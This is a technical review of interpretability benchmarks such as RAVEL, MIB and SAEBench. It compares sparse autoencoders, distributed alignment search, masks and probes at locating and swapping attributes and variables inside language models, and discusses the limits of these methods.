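A perfect score may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so a swap that moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe requires the model to give inconsistent facts. If a model computes the continent from the country, no method can separate the two, and a low score accurately reflects how the model works.

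### How each method chooses what to swap

Huang and colleagues made all the swaps in the residual stream, at the last token of the entity's name. They call a method's mapping to new coordinates a featurizer. The feature for an attribute is the set of coordinates to swap. This set can contain hundreds of coordinates, so a high score does not mean that a single direction or latent represents the attribute.

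- Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the principal components as coordinates. A linear classifier with an L1 penalty then learns to predict the attribute, and the feature consists of the components with weights above a threshold.
- The SAE goes through the same selection step, with latents instead of components. It had 16,384 latents and trained on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type.
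- The adversarial linear probe removes a subspace from the activation while a classifier tries to predict the attribute from what is left. Training looks for the subspace whose removal hurts the classifier most, and this subspace is the feature.
- Differential binary masking keeps the original neurons as coordinates. It gives each neuron a weight between 0 (keep the base's value) and 1 (take the source's value), and training gradually forces the weights to one end or the other.
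- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace itself. It runs the model with the swap in place and adjusts the subspace until the model gives the source's value.

The versions of masking and DAS just described optimize only for Cause. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task versions, which add a second loss term that is lower when the model keeps the base's value on prompts about other attributes.

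| Method | What its labels specify | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement of the activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Attribute values, for selection only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Attribute values, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masking | Correct answers for Cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task masking | Correct answers for Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
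| DAS | Correct answers for Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Correct answers for Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE and the probe score almost the same on new entities, and the probe scores about four points higher on new templates. Both score well below multi-task DAS. A score near 50 may not mean that a method half succeeded.

### The score for changing nothing

Consider an intervention that has no effect at all. Prompts about other attributes keep their answers, so Iso equals the model's ordinary accuracy a. A prompt about the target attribute also keeps its answer, which counts for Cause only if the base and the source happen to share the value. If a share s of the pairs do, then

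Disentangle = ½ × (a + s·a)

The score is 47.5% with a = 95% and s = 0, and about 59% with s = 25%. The definitions of Cause and Iso do not exclude pairs with equal values, but the results suggest that Huang and colleagues left them out. The attribute "size" has only four values (millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres), so at least a quarter of random pairs would have the same value, and even an intervention that did nothing would have a Cause of about 25%. Masking had a Cause of only 2.0% on this attribute, with an Iso of 98.0%. Texture has two values, so the minimum Cause would be near 50%, but masking had a Cause of 30.0%.

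So doing nothing scores about 48 on this benchmark, and the SAE's scores of 48.6 and 46.8 are no better. When the attribute was a city's language, swapping the SAE's latents left other attributes unchanged in 91.8% of cases but changed the language correctly in only 5.0%. Huang and colleagues tuned each method for the highest Disentangle score on validation data, and for a method that can't isolate an attribute, the best setting may be one that hardly changes anything.

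| Entity split | Changing nothing (half the accuracy) | SAE | Adversarial probe | DAS | Multi-task DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 49 | 52.8 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 47 | 48.2 | 55.8 | 55.5 | 60.8 |
| Verb | 48 | 48.1 | 41.9 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| Physical object | 47 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Occupation | 48 | 41.1 | 46.9 | 51.8 | 56.0 |

On verbs, even multi-task DAS scores barely higher than changing nothing would, with an Iso of 90.2% and a Cause of 8.8%. Its average of 60.1 combines clear success on cities with failure on verbs.

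At the other extreme, an intervention that copied everything perfectly would have a Cause near 100% and an Iso near 0%, which also average about 50. Full replacement scored only about 40 because the swap covers a single token at a single layer. PCA usually did best when it swapped the most components, so its results suggest what happened under full replacement. On cities it had a Cause of 42.2% and an Iso of 35.2%, so in many cases the model probably gave an answer that was right for neither city. Scores below 48 are therefore a sign of damage, including the SAE's 41.1 on occupations.

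A later result confirms that a method can get a relatively high RAVEL score by changing very little. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a new method whose Cause was between 2% and 22% on the five entity types and whose Iso was between 95% and 99%. This version hardly ever changed the target attribute, yet its score of 54.8 was higher than six of the eight entries for the Entity split in the original table. Any report of RAVEL results therefore needs to give Cause and Iso separately.

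### Attributes that no method separates

Two pairs of city attributes stayed entangled under all five supervised methods: country with language, and latitude with longitude. When Huang and colleagues swapped the feature for one attribute in a pair, the other attribute changed too, even with multi-task DAS, which is trained specifically to prevent this. The methods have different training objectives, so their agreement suggests that the entanglement comes from Llama2-7B rather than the methods. This isn't proof, because all five methods act at the same token and none can find a curved representation.

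Other pairs were hard to separate only for methods that don't account for Iso. With plain DAS, swapping a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Time zone names usually start with the continent, as in "Europe/Moscow", so the text of the two answers overlaps. Multi-task DAS largely separated the two attributes. Language and continent were also separable.

Scores also depend on the layer. When the attribute was a city's country, the features that multi-task DAS found in early layers failed on new cities. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 onwards, and Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where Disentangle peaked. A model may therefore separate two attributes at one layer but not at another, so a low score at a single layer is weak evidence that the whole model mixes them. Huang and colleagues searched all the layers and reported each method's highest score.

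### Choosing the tokens as well as the subspace

The original benchmark makes the swap only at the last token of the name, but a model may spread a fact over several tokens. HyperDAS removes this restriction by adding a second network, which takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the activations of both prompts as input. It then pairs up tokens between the prompts and constructs the subspace to swap. On Llama3-8B, a newer Meta model, HyperDAS scored 84.7 when Sun and colleagues trained a separate network for each entity type, and 80.7 with one network for all five. Multi-task DAS scored 76.0 on the same model.

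Searching for tokens gives the network new ways to score well without finding the attribute. It could learn to make a swap only when the base prompt asks about the target attribute. Cause and Iso would then both be high, although the network had not separated the attributes. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the base prompt that reveals which attribute it asks about. They also penalized the network for copying one source token into many base tokens.

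Some doubt remains about where the extra points come from. In the best version, the network usually read the attribute from the last token of the source's name and wrote it into the second-to-last token of the base's name. If a token position stores the country, reading and writing should happen at the same position. Sun and colleagues trained a symmetric version that favours this, and with one network per entity type it scored 76.9, about the same as multi-task DAS. Most of the improvement therefore depends on being free to read and write at different positions. This may reflect how the model moves information, or HyperDAS may have learned to edit the model. The second possibility is a general worry about subspaces trained on the model's output.

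HyperDAS also found nearly the same subspace for latitude and longitude, which supports the earlier finding on a different model. Multi-task DAS had a Cause score of 8.8% on verbs in Llama2-7B and 74.3% in Llama3-8B. RAVEL scores depend on the model and set-up as well as the method, so comparing scores from different models doesn't show which method is better.

### What the SAE is up against in the original table

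The original table compares the SAE with methods that had much more supervision. The classifier that picked the SAE's latents used only attribute values, not the effect of a swap. DAS was trained on that effect, and multi-task DAS was trained on both components of the final score. Huang and colleagues say that more supervision unsurprisingly gave better results. The 11.5-point gap between the SAE and multi-task DAS on the Entity split may therefore come from the dictionary, the way the classifier chose latents, or both.

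Comparisons between methods with the same supervision are easier to interpret. Masking and DAS both train on the answers after a swap, but masking can only select existing neurons, while DAS can use any direction. DAS led by 4.3 points on new entities and 7.5 on new templates. With multi-task training, it led by 6.4 and 11.7 points. This is good evidence that Llama2-7B spreads these attributes across neurons, a situation where SAEs should in theory help.

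The adversarial probe is the method in the table most similar to an ordinary linear probe, and its results show that reading an attribute accurately does not guarantee control over it. At layer 7, linear probes predicted the biological category of new objects with 90% accuracy. When Huang and colleagues swapped the adversarial probe's subspace at that layer, the category changed correctly in only 31% of cases. The subspace may have held information that later layers do not use, or the model may also have used category information from elsewhere. A larger subspace would probably have raised Cause and lowered Iso, since methods in general showed this trade-off.

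The SAE was also trained on only 100,000 sentences per entity type, whereas SAEs usually train on billions of activations. Its score is therefore weak evidence about SAEs trained at the usual scale.

The second was reconstruction error. PCA, DAS and the adversarial probe use rotations, which are exactly invertible, so the swap leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. An SAE replaces the whole activation with an approximation. Information lost in the approximation can lower both Cause and Iso, even if the latents separate the attributes. Huang and colleagues warn that an SAE with a larger error represents the model less faithfully.

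One remedy is to compute the SAE's reconstruction error before the swap and add it back afterwards. *SAEBench* tried this in its own version of RAVEL, and it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02 and lowered the Cause score too. A likely reason is that the error still contains traces of the base's attributes. If part of "Paris is in France" is in the error, adding it back works against the swap. The biological-weapons study had already found that a classifier could use the reconstruction error almost as well as the latents. Leaving the error out therefore loses information about every attribute, but adding it back partly preserves the old value of the target attribute.

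### Four SAEs on GPT-2 small

A fairer test gives the neurons, the SAE latents and the DAS subspace the same kind of training. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, did this for two attributes of a city, its country and its continent. They learned a binary mask over the coordinates of each space, using the answers after a swap as labels. Their four SAEs were a TopK SAE from OpenAI, one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research trained partly on the model's output.

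GPT-2 small is a weak model, so the prompts contained five worked examples, and only 40 cities passed the filter, which required single-token names and facts the model knew. Pairing each city with every city, including itself, gave 1,600 swaps per attribute. Chaudhary and Geiger randomly sampled the training and test sets from these pairs, so the same cities occurred in both. They chose this to give the SAEs their best chance.

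| Layer 1 | Swapping the country: country changes / continent stays | Swapping the continent: continent changes / country stays | Disentangle scores | Facts that survive SAE reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% / 46% | 48% / 97% | 71, 72 | 100% |
| DAS | 94% / 93% | 94% / 99% | 94, 96 | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% / 51% | 49% / 97% | 73, 73 | 95% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% / 36% | 37% / 52% | 43, 45 | 47% to 56% |
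| Apollo SAE, first version | 84% / 24% | 24% / 81% | 54, 52 | 35% to 67% |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86% / 33% | 32% / 82% | 59, 57 | 0% to 1% |

At layer 5, the OpenAI SAE scored 70 on both attributes, slightly below the neurons, and the other SAEs scored between 39 and 64. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the SAEs struggle to match neurons and score far below DAS.

Reconstruction error explains part of this. An SAE that preserves only half of the model's facts cannot score well, however cleanly its latents separate them. The figure for the second Apollo SAE is puzzling, though, because if its reconstruction erased the model's knowledge of cities, the model should not have answered 86% of the country prompts correctly after a swap. For the OpenAI SAE, reconstruction error can't be the main problem, because 95% of the facts survived and DAS still scored more than 20 points higher.

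The neurons are a weaker baseline than their score of about 72 suggests. The 1,600 pairs include pairs with equal values, such as each city with itself, so an intervention that does nothing scores above 50. If 24 of the 40 cities were on one continent, 12 on a second and 4 on a third, 46% of the pairs would share a continent. Copying everything when the target is the country would change the country every time and leave the continent correct in 46% of cases. Copying nothing when the target is the continent would preserve the country every time and give the "new" continent in 46% of cases. Both would score 73, the average of 100 and 46.

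The results for the neurons are similar. Their mask swapped 89% of the neurons for the country and only 12% for the continent, and the continent was right slightly less than half the time in both cases. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies follow the same pattern, so its tie with the neurons may mean that neither separated the two attributes at all. DAS clearly separated them, with at least 93% accuracy in every column. GPT-2 small had separate subspaces for country and continent, but no selection of latents from any of these four dictionaries matched them.

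### SAEBench's version and its score of 0.71

SAEBench includes RAVEL in its standard tests, with changes that raise the scores. Its version covers two entity types with three attributes each: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. For each attribute, SAEBench trains a mask over the SAE's latents on 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Iso, and tests the mask on 3,000 others. The main results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

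*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents had a Disentangle score of 0.706 and a Cause score of 0.676 on this version, which implies an Iso score of about 0.74. The Disentangle score hardly varied between repeated runs. For several reasons, it would be wrong to conclude from this score that the SAE outperforms multi-task DAS, which scored 60.1 and 65.6 out of 100 in the original table.

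The attributes are easier, to begin with. SAEBench leaves out verbs and occupations, on which nearly every method did badly, and also latitude and longitude. Averaging the original Llama2-7B results over just the six attributes that SAEBench uses changes them considerably:

| Llama2-7B, Entity split | All attributes | SAEBench's six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, latents chosen by a classifier | 48.6 | 52 |
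| Multi-task masking of neurons | 53.7 | 64 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 73 |

These averages are only roughly comparable, because Iso in the original data also covers the attributes that SAEBench drops. They still suggest that the choice of attributes alone adds more than ten points to the scores of the methods that learn from interventions.

SAEBench also selects latents differently. The original study used a classifier to choose them from attribute values. SAEBench learns a mask from the results of swaps and optimises it for both parts of the score, which gives the SAE the supervision that multi-task masking had. The closest entry in the original data is therefore the score of 64 for multi-task masking of neurons, though it comes from a different model. SAEBench also uses a different SAE, which has four times as many latents and was trained on ordinary text.

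On its version of the task, *SAEBench* reports 0.87 for a combination of multi-task DAS and masking, against 0.71 for the Gemma Scope SAE. Some of the difference may come from training, since SAEBench trained the combination for ten epochs and the SAE masks for two because the combination had more parameters to fit. But DAS also scored higher than the SAE on GPT-2 small. Where researchers have given an SAE and DAS similar supervision, the supervised subspace has scored clearly higher.

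SAEBench is more informative about differences between SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at ordinary levels of sparsity, with an L0 between 40 and 200, and other designs beat the original ReLU type. But scores were highest for SAEs with an L0 above 400, which is far less sparse than researchers normally choose. SAEBench attributes this to strong sparsity forcing several concepts into one latent. If so, the sparsity that is supposed to make latents readable also makes it harder to change one attribute at a time.

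A high score does not show that the latents capture an attribute completely. SAEBench notes that changing a few important latents can be enough to change the answer, even when many others also represent the attribute. It therefore adds tests that set latents to zero, which removes a concept only if the researcher has found all of its latents.

### Random dictionaries score as well

*AdaptiveK* (2025) introduced an SAE that varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the input. It cited its results on RAVEL and two related tests as confirmation of "exceptionally clean separation" between attributes. This conclusion assumes that only a dictionary with well-separated latents can score well.

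*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested that assumption with SAEs that could not have learned a proper dictionary. One kind kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another let them move only slightly. A third kept its encoder random, so chance determined which texts activated each latent, though training could still adjust a threshold. The rest of each SAE trained as usual on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. On SAEBench's version of RAVEL, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

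The learned mask probably explains much of this. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B in this study had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. With so many directions available and thousands of labelled swaps as training data, the mask can select a useful subspace even when no single latent has a meaning. The original method, which chose latents with a classifier, would be less able to compensate for a bad dictionary because it doesn't use the effects of swaps, but it could also miss good latents.

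A trained SAE that scores 0.72 may still contain latents that separate country from language, but the score is not evidence of this, because a random SAE with the same kind of mask does equally well. A stricter test could limit the mask to a handful of latents, where a random SAE should do much worse, and report the random SAE's score beside the trained one's.

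## Locating the variables a model reasons with

RAVEL covers facts that a user can ask for directly in a prompt, such as a city's country. A model may also compute values that never appear in its answers. For example, a language model adding 17 and 25 might represent the one carried from the units to the tens in its activations. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of finding such values. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding the components a model needs for a whole task. The other tests DAS, masks over neurons or SAE latents, and other methods for finding single variables.

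### Testing for a carried one

The researcher first guesses how the model solves the task and writes the guess as a causal model, a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For adding two-digit numbers, the variables are the four input digits, the carry (1 if the units sum to 10 or more, otherwise 0) and the digits of the result. The researcher then looks for features of an activation that act as one of these variables, and this pairing is called the alignment. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where". The underlying theory comes from *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

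To test an alignment, the researcher picks a base problem and a counterfactual one, for example 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. In the base problem, 7 and 5 make 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual, 0 and 7 make 7, so the carry is 0. Putting this 0 into the causal model for 17 + 25 leaves the units digit at 2 and makes the tens digit 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, which gives 32.

The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network by setting the aligned features to their values on 30 + 47 while the network processes 17 + 25. If the network outputs 32, it matches the causal model. An output of 42 would mean the swap had no effect, and 72 would suggest that the features hold the tens digit of the answer (the first 7 of 77) instead of the carry.

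Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the two agree:

IIA = pairs on which the network and the causal model give the same output after the swap / all pairs

Mueller and colleagues leave out pairs in which the network gets either problem wrong without a swap. A high IIA means the features behave like the variable on the remaining pairs. The causal model may still not be the only correct description, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that many algorithms can align with the same network.

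### Results by task and model

Two of the benchmark's tasks are multiple-choice. MCQA asks for the colour of an object, which the prompt states, and ARC (Easy) consists of school science questions. The causal model for both has an order variable (the position of the correct option) and an answer variable (its letter). Suppose the base question has options A to D and the last, D, is correct, while the counterfactual has options Q to T and the second, R, is correct. Swapping in the counterfactual's answer variable should produce R. Swapping in its order variable should produce B, the letter of the second option in the base question.

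DAS works as it did on RAVEL. The masks select neurons (here, any single dimension of the activation), principal components, or latents from Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama. The last method in the table swaps the whole activation. Each cell shows the IIA in per cent averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Task and model | Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
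|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 2B | Answer | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| | Order | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 8B | Answer | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| | Order | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | Answer | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
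| | Order | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | Answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| | Order | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Answer | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| | Order | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| RAVEL, Gemma-2 2B | Continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
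| | Country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 8B | Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| | Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| | Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Addition, Gemma-2 2B | Carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
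| Addition, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row except addition with Gemma. Neurons have a higher average than SAE latents in all 16 rows that include both, by about seven points overall. At the best layer, the latents lead in three of those rows, by one point each.

The score at the best layer is a poor measure of how well a method locates the answer variable. At the last layer and last token, the network is about to output the letter, so copying the whole activation is bound to copy the answer. A mask over neurons can do the same by selecting every neuron. Mueller and colleagues limited DAS to half the dimensions for this variable, so it can't copy the whole activation. This probably explains why its best score for Gemma on ARC is 94, while the neuron mask's is 99. Averages across layers are more informative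 because they also reflect how well a method separates the answer from the order at earlier layers.

As in the original RAVEL, a swap that changes nothing still earns points. It scores at least 50 in the RAVEL rows because half the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same. For a city's country, the SAE latents do no better, with averages of 49 and 50, and DAS reaches only 57 and 58. For the carry, a swap that changes nothing scores about 25. All five methods score close to this with Gemma, and Mueller and colleagues describe those results as chance.

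Llama's scores for addition are higher, but the feature behind them may not be the carry. Half the counterfactuals were designed to change the carry while keeping much else fixed. For the base 17 + 75, one such counterfactual is 11 + 71. Without its carry, 17 + 75 would give 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a feature that holds the tens digit of the answer passes the test just as well as one that holds the carry. Mueller and colleagues report total failure with randomly chosen counterfactuals, where the two differ. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form.

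The benchmark includes a fifth task, indirect object identification, in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The score is the squared error between how strongly GPT-2 small prefers one name and the preference the causal model predicts. DAS had errors of 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for its identity, compared with 2.22 and 2.35 for masked neurons and 2.45 and 2.82 for whole activations. Mueller and colleagues report no SAE result for this task.

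### What "not better than neurons" means

Mueller and colleagues conclude that "SAE features are not better than neurons". This claim applies to finding variables that a researcher has already specified, using masks trained on labelled swaps. It does not cover discovering new variables or whether single latents are easier to understand than single neurons. The masks had no penalty on size, so they could combine hundreds of neurons, none of which needed to mean anything alone. DAS outperformed masked neurons, which suggests, as it did on the original RAVEL, that neurons are the wrong units.

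Each swap kept the reconstruction error of the base input, which put the latents at a disadvantage and often lowered their scores by about two points on SAEBench's RAVEL. This may be why the latents' best score for the answer on ARC with Gemma is 89, while swapping the whole activation gives 100. In the RAVEL rows, the latents trail the neurons by one to four points, and the error could explain much of that gap, but the gaps of 9 to 14 points on ARC look too large for it to explain. Mueller and colleagues also say they did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method.

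On ARC, SAE latents are the worst option apart from swapping the whole activation, but on RAVEL they are slightly ahead of principal components in all six rows. The paper's general claim that they are the worst option apart from a full swap therefore doesn't hold on RAVEL.

### Non-linear featurizers in the 2025 shared task

The benchmark's leaderboard is open to new methods, and BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, invited entries in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team entered the track for variables, with two extensions of DAS. The first, called non-linear, adds a small neural network to the featurizer:

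h = GeLU(W₁x), then x̂ = tanh(W₂h)

GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The second extension, called orthogonal, removes the extra layer and keeps only the tanh.

| Model and variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Llama, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
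| Llama, MCQA answer | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Llama, MCQA order | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Qwen, MCQA answer | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Qwen, MCQA order | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Llama, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

Both extensions gained 8 to 12 points on RAVEL and much less on MCQA, while the orthogonal one gained nothing on addition. The simpler featurizer did as well as the more flexible one on RAVEL, and Arad and colleagues say that the small network operates only during training. If the final swap is linear, the gain may come from finding a better linear subspace rather than from Llama storing facts about cities non-linearly.

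Arad and colleagues warn that a very expressive featurizer might find a variable the model doesn't have, and they ask for more controls. Researchers have raised two forms of this worry about supervised alignment, and one applies even to a single linear direction.

### Directions that work through dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping in another input's value along a direction can change a model's output as intended even though the model doesn't use that direction to carry the variable. This can happen when the direction is the sum of two others. One is disconnected, meaning its value differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning its value could affect the output but is the same on all normal inputs. Because the inputs differ along the disconnected direction, a swap along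 the sum also changes the value along the dormant one, which changes the output.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), then y = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

Only the third hidden unit passes the input to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, staying at 0. A base input of 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's component along (1, 1, 0) with the source's changes the base's hidden units to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the third unit still has the base's value of 1.

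Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to look for one direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched the feed-forward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after layer 8. Both lie between the components that send this information and those that receive it.

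Their measure uses the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct name. This difference averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. The table gives the share of this preference that a swap removes. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average after the swap.

| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
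| DAS direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward activation slightly helped the model, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half the preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, nearly all of the effect remained after the same test.

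Feed-forward layers have room for many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, these layers compress 3,072 dimensions into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in any feed-forward layer that lies between two components that pass on a variable. They also link the effect to fact editing, where a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact even when the layer doesn't store it. Activating a dormant pathway would explain how this happens.

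The people behind DAS rejected the term "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can qualify as illusions under the definition, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The three-unit network shows how the first point can arise. Its third unit, the one that does carry the signal, also splits into a disconnected and a dormant part:

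(0, 0, 1) = (⅓, −⅓, ⅔) + (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓)

The first part has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−⅓) + ⅔ = 0. The second is zero on every input, because −⅓x + ⅓x = 0. So splitting a direction this way can't by itself show that the direction is spurious.

Makelov and colleagues conceded that the distinction is artificial in their small network, where rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. But in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. They also found that the swap produces feed-forward output values that do not occur on normal inputs. This is stronger evidence than the split alone, because it suggests that the swap creates a signal the layer does not normally produce.

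The objection applies only weakly to the benchmark's results, because Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and the swaps for every task except indirect object identification take place there. They still recommend further checks, such as removing the disconnected part and repeating the swap.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any model

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear featurizer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

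- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs give the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. Each activation corresponds to exactly one input, and every output can be produced by some activation. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's output and select an activation that makes the network produce it. The reasoning then happens in the map rather than in the network.

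Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks of various sizes. Their main language task was indirect object identification with Pythia models, and the variable was which of two orders the names came in. The largest maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task and so fall outside the theorem. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task.

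The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose along with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map had almost perfect IIA at every step, including before training began. In this experiment, only the linear score depended on what the model had learned.

A non-linear map also hid differences between layers. In a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but the non-linear map was nearly perfect at every layer.

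Sutter and colleagues themselves give the most direct reply, which is that the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. It doesn't show that a researcher could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, and they describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting. One algorithm in the small network, which copies the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the non-linear map was too small. The reply is weaker against the Pythia results because those scores come from held-out pairs.

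Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and compare it with the debate over control tasks, where a more powerful probe likewise found more attributes but gave weaker evidence that the network represents them. Researchers have already applied selectivity to causal abstraction, and networks with random weights offer another control. The benchmark would have to change to include these networks, because it discards examples that the network answers wrongly.

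If a non-linear featurizer scored 95 on the carry variable, for example, we could not tell from the score alone whether Llama stores the carry non-linearly or the featurizer had learned to add.

### SAEs against supervised dictionaries

A supervised dictionary can also be built from simple averages, without using the effects of swaps. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), the three researchers who described the dormant pathways built one this way and used it as a standard for judging SAEs. They again studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified the groups of attention heads that perform the task. Each sentence in the task has three attributes: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

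The dictionary has one direction for every value of every attribute. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is

u(Mary) = mean activation when the indirect object is Mary − mean activation over all sentences

Adding the directions for a sentence's three attributes to the overall mean gives a reconstruction of its activation. To change the indirect object from John to Mary, the researcher subtracts u(John) and adds u(Mary). An SAE has the same form, since it adds up its active latents, so comparing it with this dictionary is fairer than comparing latents with a trained subspace. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with the dictionary in three tests.

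The first test checks whether the reconstructions contain the information the task needs. Replacing the activations with reconstructions should preserve the model's preference for the correct name, and deleting the reconstructions should destroy it. ReLU SAEs trained on activations from the task's own sentences did well in both respects, but SAEs trained on ordinary web text did not.

The second test measures control. The researcher changes one attribute by removing at most one latent from an activation and adding at most one, the same limit as for an edit with the supervised dictionary. An edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the real activation of the altered sentence. The test also records how much of the reconstruction the edit removed, because an SAE with one latent for each combination of the three attributes could pass by overwriting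 the whole reconstruction.

ReLU SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to activate a latent from its strength, and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. They did best when the researchers picked the latents that brought the activation closest to its target. Picking latents by how well they matched the attribute (their F1 score) worked less well, so the most useful latents were not always those with the clearest meaning.

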